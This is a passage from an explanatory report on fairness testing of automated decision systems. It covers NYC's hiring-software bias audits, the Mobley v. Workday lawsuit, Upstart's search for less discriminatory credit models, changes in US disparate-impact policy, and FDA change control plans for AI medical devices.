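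Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made a similar argument. He warned that reweighting for nationality could leave women with a migration background worse off, and that correcting for this group could hide unfairness to its members in certain neighbourhoods. Each further subdivision also leaves fewer cases to test. But he considered the project "fundamentally a bad idea" even with good tools, because it judged people by data on others' past behaviour. Amnesty International (2023) considers it practically impossible to build such systems without bias.

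Narayanan makes this argument more generally, using COMPAS as his example. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still have asked whether the state should detain anyone for a crime they might commit. He regards fairness metrics as a way to diagnose problems and warns against treating them as constraints to satisfy. He considers explanations and a right to appeal more important, though even these may not win people's trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

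Smart Check had been in development for years, but Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of it only in the month the pilot was due to begin. She thought politicians should have debated when profiling is justified, and wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly selected might receive an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

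## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires some hiring software to be tested for bias. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers can keep using the software whatever the results, whereas Amsterdam, which chose to test its welfare model for bias, dropped the model when the results were bad.

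### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help decide whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law also covers early screening, as long as the job is tied to an office in the city. Software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply is exempt, because those people have not applied for a specific job.

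The tool must also "substantially assist" or replace human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the city's narrow definition, under which the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor, or override a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds. An employer that treats a score as one of several equal considerations needs no audit, and each employer judges for itself whether it does so.

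An employer covered by the law may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't be someone who works for the employer or the vendor, helped build the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer must publish a summary of the audit that gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. Vendors have no duties under the law, although they may arrange an audit for their customers.

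Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. The city says the law requires no particular action in response to the results, and refers employers to existing laws against discrimination. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.40 has complied with the law, though the published ratio may give rejected applicants a reason to sue.

### Auditing a tool that selects and a tool that scores

In this invented example of a tool that selects candidates, 1,000 people apply:

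| | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Women | 192 of 400 (48%) | 33 of 100 (33%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |
| All | 392 of 800 (49%) | 83 of 200 (41.5%) | 475 of 1,000 (47.5%) |

The impact ratio for women is 45 / 50 = 0.90, and for Black applicants it is 41.5 / 49 = 0.85. Both are above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, but the ratio for Black women is 33 / 50 = 0.66. The tool treats Black men and white women about as well as white men, so including them in the totals for Black applicants and for women hides the problem. This is the best argument for the law's requirement that audits cover combinations of sex and race.

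Combining race and sex also produces smaller groups. With 100 Black women, the 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 0.49 to 0.89, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true ratio could be above 0.80. The city does not require auditors to report such intervals. It also lets them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 5,000 applicants could omit a group of 99 people.

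Many tools score each applicant instead of selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 550 from group A and 450 from group B are above the median. Group B's impact ratio is 45 / 55 = 0.82.

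But an employer with few vacancies might interview only the top 10%. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the 200 highest scorers will include about 122 people from group A and 78 from group B. The ratio among those interviewed is then 78 / 122 = 0.64. A small difference in average scores produces a lower ratio near the top than at the median, where the audit measures it. An auditor who knew the employer's cutoff could calculate the ratio there, and the law allows auditors to add such figures, but it requires only the ratio at the median.

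### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they weren't hiring for similar jobs. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

Suppose that at one bank the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.50. At nine other employers combined, it selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, a ratio of 0.95. The bank can publish the pooled ratio, and a woman who looks up the audit before applying there will not learn that the tool selects women at half the rate of men at that bank.

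Pooling data from several employers can also create a disparity that none of them has individually. If one employer selects 60% of both the men and the women who apply, and another selects 20% of both, each has an impact ratio of 1.00. But if 800 men and 200 women apply to the first, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.54.

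Pooling data is useful because a small employer may have too few applicants to calculate meaningful ratios on its own. The city could keep that benefit while requiring employers with enough data to publish their own ratios next to the pooled ones.

### Age, disability and relevance to the job

Local Law 144 takes its categories from a report that larger US employers already file with the federal government. The report records sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told it would be too hard to measure.

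Impact ratios for disability are hard to calculate because many applicants don't disclose a disability and the city bars auditors from guessing group membership. A single ratio for all disabled people would also combine applicants whom a tool may treat quite differently, such as a blind person and someone with a gap in employment after cancer treatment. Evaluators can still test for disability bias without applicants' personal data by adding a year of medical leave to a CV and checking whether the score changes. They can test for age bias the same way by changing the graduation date.

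The audit also doesn't examine whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that selected at random would do well in the audit, with ratios close to 1.00 for every large group. In a lawsuit, an employer whose selection method disadvantages a protected group can defend the method by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer that has met all the requirements of Local Law 144 may have no evidence for that defence.

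### What employers and the city did

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13. Another search for every published audit had found only 116 by November 2024.

The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software does not "substantially assist" its decisions, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the 4.6% is not a compliance rate. The published ratios are probably not typical either, because an employer that dislikes its results has good reason not to publish them when the fine for a first violation is at most $500 and a discrimination suit could cost far more.

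The city did little to find out which explanation was right. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 that found the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to the HR website Employsome, city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones, and 75% of the auditors' calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software went to the wrong place. Complaints could hardly have made up for weak inspections. Applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025).

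The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, a law firm, told employers in January 2026 to prepare for tougher enforcement. Better inspections would produce more audits, but these would still have no pass mark and could use pooled data.

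### The lawsuit against Workday

Applicants who believe software rejected them unfairly can also sue. The most important US case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications, and two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are reportedly customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software without getting one, and that some rejections came within hours.

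A long run of rejections proves little by itself, so the court needs data on groups to distinguish bias from bad luck. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, cites testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But if Mobley applied for jobs that go to one applicant in 100, his chance of 100 straight rejections would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

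The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong" or "low". Spotlight rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Fetch might well fall outside Local Law 144, which does not cover searches for people who have not applied for the job being filled.

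Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the court held that Workday could nevertheless be liable as the employers' agent. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, the court reasoned that an employer can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to someone else, and that an agent that takes it on can be liable too. The court dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, so the case is about disparate impact.

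*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains an example from the ruling that best shows the limits of the theory. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the company that made the program does not become an agent of the employer, since the program plays no role in judging applicants. Workday's tools allegedly do play one, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The employer is therefore responsible for a criterion it chose, but Workday may share responsibility for a ranking its AI produced.

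In June 2026 the court also let claims under California's employment law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not a customer is also liable.

The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025 it applied a lenient test and let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which more than 15,000 other applicants over 40 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as class actions. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the age collective, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

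The age claim also faces a legal obstacle. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and the trade publication HR Dive reports that Workday relied on those rulings in January. The rulings don't bind the court in California, which reached the opposite conclusion in 2017.

### What test results could prove

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) requires the plaintiffs to show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify the specific practice at issue, and show that the practice caused the impact. A bias audit under Local Law 144 can help show only the disparate impact. It does not help with age discrimination, the only claim for which a collective has been preliminarily certified.

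Causation is harder to show, because applicants over 40 might fare worse at an employer for reasons unrelated to the software. The natural test is to compare employers that enabled a feature with employers that did not, and Workday has pointed to a version of this comparison. Among the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, and Workday says that applicants report the same rejections and silence from both groups. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail whether or not an employer uses them. A tool could halve older applicants' chances and nearly all of them would still report a rejection.

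A better test would follow each employer over time. If the impact ratio for older applicants fell from 0.90 to 0.70 at employers that switched on the feature and stayed at 0.90 at the others, it would be hard to attribute the drop to anything but the feature. If the ratio stayed the same in both groups, Workday would have a strong defence.

So far, nobody in the case has the data to run this test. The employers own the applicants' records. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over the records because Workday does not control them, although some of the employers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. In July the court confirmed that Workday does not possess the records either, because they are in password-protected accounts that it may not freely open. Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs did obtain do not record age, and that the plaintiffs' expert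 gave no opinion on causation.

Workday has itself tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see those results either. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the May ruling treats the results as confidential communication between lawyer and client. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and no regulator had received the data. A Workday fact sheet mentioning the bias testing did not change this. However, Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to an analysis by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, summarised by PYMNTS.

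This complicates risk management, because a company tests for bias so that its engineers can correct what they find and measure again. That is a business use, so the results could end up in court. Maatman and his colleagues, who advise employers, recommend having lawyers direct the testing. A company that follows this advice strictly might keep the results from the people who could fix the product. It also can't easily use confidential results to prove that its software is fair, because a party that relies on such material in court normally has to disclose it. Strydom concludes that customers can't count on a vendor's tests and need their own evidence, including a record of which features they switched on and why.

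Workday's defence also raises doubts about pooled audits. Workday says the challenged features came from two companies, were trained on different data and depend on each customer's settings. If so, an average over many customers reveals little about any one of them.

### CVs that differ only in the name

Researchers can get around the lack of data by writing the applications themselves. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan of the University of Washington took more than 550 CVs and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave the CVs 120 names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, and had three language models rate how well each CV matched each job, for a total of more than three million comparisons.

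The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the statistical tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Each test covered a whole batch of CVs, so these percentages measure how consistently the models favoured one group, not how many interviews a Black applicant would lose. The study used open models of a kind that developers build into search tools, and nobody has shown that Workday's products behave the same way.

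A later experiment found bias in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview a candidate. They found little bias with a simple prompt that told the models not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men, despite the warnings against discrimination. Editing a model's internal representations of race and gender usually reduced the difference to less than one percentage point.

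Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures are weak evidence about today's software. The reversal matters more because it shows that an employer can't assume it knows which group a model disadvantages. A test with a simple prompt may also miss discrimination that appears when the prompt includes the real job advertisement. Like the tests with altered patient identities, tests with altered names miss indirect bias, for example against people with gaps in employment. Impact ratios from real applicants can reveal such bias, which is a good reason to use both methods.

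### California's rules and Colorado's replaced law

California does not require bias audits, but under employment regulations in force since October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination claim about an automated system can consider whether the employer tested for bias. It can also consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, the results, and how the employer responded to them. A lack of testing can count against the employer. Employers must also keep the data from such systems for four years, which should make cases like Mobley's easier to decide.

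These rules give employers a reason to act on audit results, which New York's law does not. An employer that found a ratio of 0.66 for Black women, changed the tool and measured again could use that record in its defence, whereas if it filed the audit and changed nothing, the audit would be evidence that it knew of the disparity and ignored it. But the employer has to disclose its results to get any credit, so it has to choose between this defence and the confidentiality that Workday obtained.

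Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most users to write impact assessments. As in the European Union, the high-risk category included hiring software. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It relies mainly on telling people that a system is involved, explaining unfavorable decisions and letting people ask for human review. A rejected applicant will therefore be able to learn why the software marked her down, but not whether it does the same to other women.

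## The search for less discriminatory credit models

A New York employer complies with the hiring law once it publishes its software's impact ratios, however low they are. US lenders have long faced the further question of whether another model could do the same job with a smaller gap between groups. They have used statistical models under anti-discrimination laws for decades, and *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes lenders' testing programmes as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. Most of this work is confidential. The best public record concerns Upstart, a Californian company whose AI evaluates applications for consumer loans funded by banks and investors. Upstart let outsiders test its model for more than three years.

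### The three-step test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans. Both forbid lenders to base decisions on race, sex and other protected characteristics, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Courts have also applied both laws to disparate impact, using a test with three steps:

1. Does the model disadvantage a protected group?
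2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. Would a less discriminatory alternative serve that need too?

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) explains that the plaintiff has to prove the first and third steps, and the lender has to justify its practice in the second. A lender whose model predicts defaults reasonably well can usually do this easily, so much depends on the third step. But a rejected applicant can hardly prove that a better model exists, because only the lender has the data to train one.

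### Searching among many models

A data scientist starts from the current model and trains variants of it. One variant might leave out a feature, another might give some past loans more weight, and a third might add a fairness term, so that the training minimises

prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates.

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ narrows the gap but lowers accuracy. The data scientist then plots each variant's accuracy against its impact ratio and discards any variant that is worse than another on both measures.

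In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants and makes 1,080 loans. It earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default.

| | Current model | A: ignores the applicant's college | B: reweights past loans | C: has a strong fairness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 600 | 580 | 570 | 555 |
| Black applicants approved | 480 | 500 | 510 | 525 |
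| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Defaults | 54 | 62 | 56 | 75 |
| Profit | $756,000 | $708,000 | $744,000 | $630,000 |

The lender can discard A, because B has a higher impact ratio and fewer defaults. C would cost the lender 17% of its profit, and few people would say that it serves the lender's purpose as well as the current model does. B would cost the lender 1.6% of its profit, and lenders and civil rights groups argue about candidates like this.

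The best of many model variants probably scored highest partly by luck, as did the best of Tortus's prompts, so the lender should measure it again on new cases.

### What the monitor found at Upstart

Upstart's credit model uses unusual data, including where borrowers went to college. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged some applicants more because they had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, test the model as an independent monitor. Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores. It now groups them by graduates' incomes, adjusted so that colleges with mostly minority students are on average equal to the others.

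The monitor had to estimate applicants' race. Lenders outside the mortgage market rarely ask for it, so they commonly estimate it from surnames and addresses. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of its four reports, describes impact ratios below 0.90 for Black applicants. The monitor had chosen 0.90, a stricter limit than the four-fifths rule, as the point below which a search for a less discriminatory model becomes necessary. It found no evidence that any single variable was a proxy for race, and differences in interest rates stayed within its limits.

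The monitor then searched for alternatives by removing combinations of variables and adjusting the settings that control training. It judged accuracy by Upstart's error score, where lower is better. The score's definition is confidential. The monitor focused mostly on two of the resulting models.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
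| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor, Relman Colfax, considered Model 2 a viable alternative and would probably have recommended it, but Upstart had replaced its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart use the same method for future versions. The monitor had also not checked whether Model 2 would predict risk less accurately for some other protected group, as its own conditions required.

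Upstart might have earned more from either alternative, because it receives a fee for each loan that an applicant accepts. The banks and investors would have borne the direct losses, although they might then have taken their money elsewhere. The profit estimates also assume that Upstart's current model is right about every borrower, so any disagreement with it counts as a mistake by the alternative. But all three models predicted too many defaults in one of the monitor's checks.

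The true cost of switching to a less discriminatory model is hard to establish because Upstart, like an employer, never learns how the people it rejected would have done. An evaluation of the alternative model therefore can't count the benefit of approving rejected applicants who would have repaid.

### Whether a small loss of accuracy is noise

By the time the monitor published its last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. The two remained deadlocked over how much accuracy a lender must give up for a less discriminatory model.

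Upstart and the monitor both used cross-validation, which splits past loans into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. Suppose the current model's error scores on five parts are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an alternative's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The current model's average is 100, with a standard error of about 7. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average, 105, is within one standard error of the current model's. Upstart would compare the models part by part and reject the alternative because its error is five points higher on every part.

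Upstart's statistical argument is stronger than the monitor's. Some parts of the data are harder for both models to predict, and subtracting one model's score from the other's removes that variation. The remaining loss is small but consistent, and the width of the monitor's range doesn't negate it.

The monitor replied that even a real difference may be too small to matter. Upstart's average error score had a standard error of 10 points, so the model it was releasing could easily turn out 10 points worse than expected. The monitor argued that if Upstart could accept that, it could also accept an alternative whose expected score was within the same range. This is a reasonable point about size, but a company can accept uncertainty about a model's score and still object to a worse expected score. Similarly, an investor who tolerates returns that vary by 10 points in either direction may still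 object to lowering the expected return by five.

The range also depends on how much testing a lender does. The monitor calculated 10 points from five parts and estimated about 5 points from the 15 or more parts Upstart uses, though it thought the second figure was probably too narrow. Model 2 was within both limits, but a lender shouldn't have to reject an alternative just because the lender measured the same loss more precisely.

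A separate experiment gives the monitor better support. A simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative were trained on loans from before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of five parts. A model's advantage on old data may therefore shrink once the economy and the applicants change. But the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which variables to remove, so the loans used to test the alternative had indirectly influenced its design.

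Lenders could avoid much of this dispute by setting a maximum loss of accuracy before the search, and some already do. Relman Colfax gives the example of a lender that keeps using a model until its accuracy on newer loans has fallen by 5%, and allows the same 5% loss for a less discriminatory alternative. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees asked why a lender that accepts such a decline as a model ages would not accept it to reduce a disparity.

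Upstart argued that it can't simply copy banks, because its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible. It said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on exactly equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing may become "window-dressing". Developers usually tune the current model for the chosen accuracy score, so almost any change is likely to lower that score.

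### How lenders search, and when they can stop

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people, a mix of lenders' staff, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Most who described a search relied on removing one feature at a time and retraining the model. This method is weak for modern AI models because the remaining features often carry much of the same information as the one removed. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in an accuracy score was meaningful.

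Executives make the final decision and can reject an alternative if they accept the legal risk. One lender often didn't test standard credit models for disparate impact, because it was confident that it could justify them as common practice.

Critics of a duty to search object that it has no natural end, since the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule for one type of search, in which a lender repeats a partly random training process. If training another model costs c, and reducing the disparity by one unit is worth b, the lender should continue as long as

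b × expected reduction in disparity from one more model > c.

If training another model costs $1,000 and the lender values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $100,000, it can stop once it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. The lender can't know the expected reduction, but the method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The lender could show this limit to a court.

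In tests on public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. Training that many is a small burden for a lender that trains models anyway. But the certificate covers only the process the lender chose to repeat. If every model uses the same flawed feature, training a thousand of them won't show what would happen without it. Someone also has to put a dollar value on a smaller gap, and the lender has a reason to choose a low figure.

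### A legal duty or a form of discrimination

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) bases its case for a duty on what researchers call model multiplicity. Unless a model is already as accurate as any model could be, others exist that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individuals. The lender's first choice is unlikely to have the smallest disparity, so a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy is almost certainly available. The disparity that it would remove serves no business purpose. The lender should conduct the search because it controls the training.

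This argument is strongest when the alternative costs nothing. The law is much less clear about alternatives that add costs. Hays and colleagues conclude from the case law that courts don't expect firms to bear significant costs, but don't let them dismiss an alternative merely because it has some cost. In 2020, the federal housing department stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it emphasized instead that some added cost does not rule out an alternative.

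Opponents of the search argue that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is itself racial discrimination. In the invented example, B would reject at least 30 white applicants whom the current model would approve, and the lender prefers B because of the race of the people it approves. Defenders of the search can answer that B doesn't use anyone's race and applies the same rule to everybody. They can add that the lender has to choose one model among many, and no applicant is entitled to the one it happened to train first.

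That answer works best when the lender uses race only to compare finished models. It is weaker for C, because a fairness term uses race in training, and it doesn't work for a model that takes race as an input, which the law generally forbids. Many lenders are much more cautious than these limits require. Black and colleagues describe teams that keep racial data, and sometimes even the test results, from the people who build the models. One engineer said builders were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see what was wrong with it. Another lender limits how often its developers can run an automatic bias test, in case they use repeated runs to work out applicants' race. Black and colleagues think lenders overestimate the legal risk and use inferior methods as a result.

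A higher approval ratio doesn't always correct unfairness, either. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes an audit of an online lender whose model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, so loans to them were less profitable than loans to others. Searching for a model that approved more Black applicants could have made that error larger. Adding race to the model could have corrected it, but that would have been illegal. Before a search, a lender should at least compare predicted and actual defaults in each group, as Upstart does.

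### The change in federal policy

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reported that a range of federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The second Trump administration has since adopted the opposing argument. Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, suggested that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution. It directed agencies to eliminate such liability from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

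In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had provided for an "effects test" since 1977. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed (law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB argues that the act, unlike some other civil rights laws, has no wording that provides for disparate-impact liability (WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*).

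The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups on better terms, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Upstart had proposed such a programme during the deadlock with its monitor, as another way to reach underserved applicants.

The rule doesn't settle what the act means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the act prohibits disparate impact. Two groups of plaintiffs are now asking judges to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The CFPB's rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact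 claims under that law.

The loss of examinations for disparate impact may matter more to lenders than the wording of the rule. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that even before the rule took effect, the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said that regular examinations by regulators, much more than lawsuits, made their companies test models and document their searches for less discriminatory ones. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

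### What states still require

States can enforce their own laws. In July 2025, less than three months after the executive order, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state's consumer protection law bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had broken this law, partly by failing to take reasonable measures against discrimination in its lending.

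The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, examined the effect of individual inputs, or checked decisions by staff who could overrule the model. Earnest had a policy requiring written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but its compliance officer never received any.

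Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college as one input. The attorney general alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest had also designed a later model partly or wholly to reproduce the decisions of the earlier system, so any bias in those decisions could have carried over. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

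Earnest now has to test its lending models and automatic rejection rules every year. It must also define events that require an additional test, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. For each model, it has to record the training data, the settings, the dates of use and the test results. It may no longer use colleges' default rates or rankings, or automatically reject applicants because they lack a green card. After an initial review and any corrections, it must report to the attorney general annually for three years.

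These duties would produce much of the evidence that was missing. But the settlement sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't explicitly require a search for less discriminatory alternatives, so Earnest could face the same disagreement as Upstart over what to do with a bad result. Part of the state's case relied on the federal credit law, which would be harder to use if courts accept the CFPB's new reading, but the claim that a lender acts unfairly when it doesn't test its models can be brought under state law alone.

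New Jersey has gone further with a regulation on disparate impact. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A broad ruling for the association could affect lenders in other states, because any search for a model with a smaller racial gap must use data or estimates of applicants' race to measure that gap.

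## Evidence for medical devices that change after approval

Earnest has to retest its lending models after certain updates and report to the attorney general once a year. Makers of medical devices in the US often need permission before they can release an update. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most devices that carry a significant risk before they go on sale, and a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. This process suits a scanner that is redesigned every few years better than an AI model that its developer may want to retrain every few months.

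US law therefore lets the FDA approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then release any change that follows the plan without asking again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on writing one. It dates from December 2024, and the current version is from August 2025.

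Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised such plans through all three main routes to market. These are 510(k) clearance for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the changes. FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. They must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the software will update itself, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

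The second part, the modification protocol, explains for each change where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, how it will test the result and how it will tell users. The protocol must include the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer must also commit to recording any failure it can't resolve and to not releasing the change that failed.

The third part is an impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias, and considers how the changes affect one another. Updates that are harmless separately may cause harm when combined. For example, one update might make an alarm less sensitive to blood pressure while another makes it depend more on blood pressure.

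### Testing a retrained alarm

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when readings suggest a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. The agency uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures below are invented.

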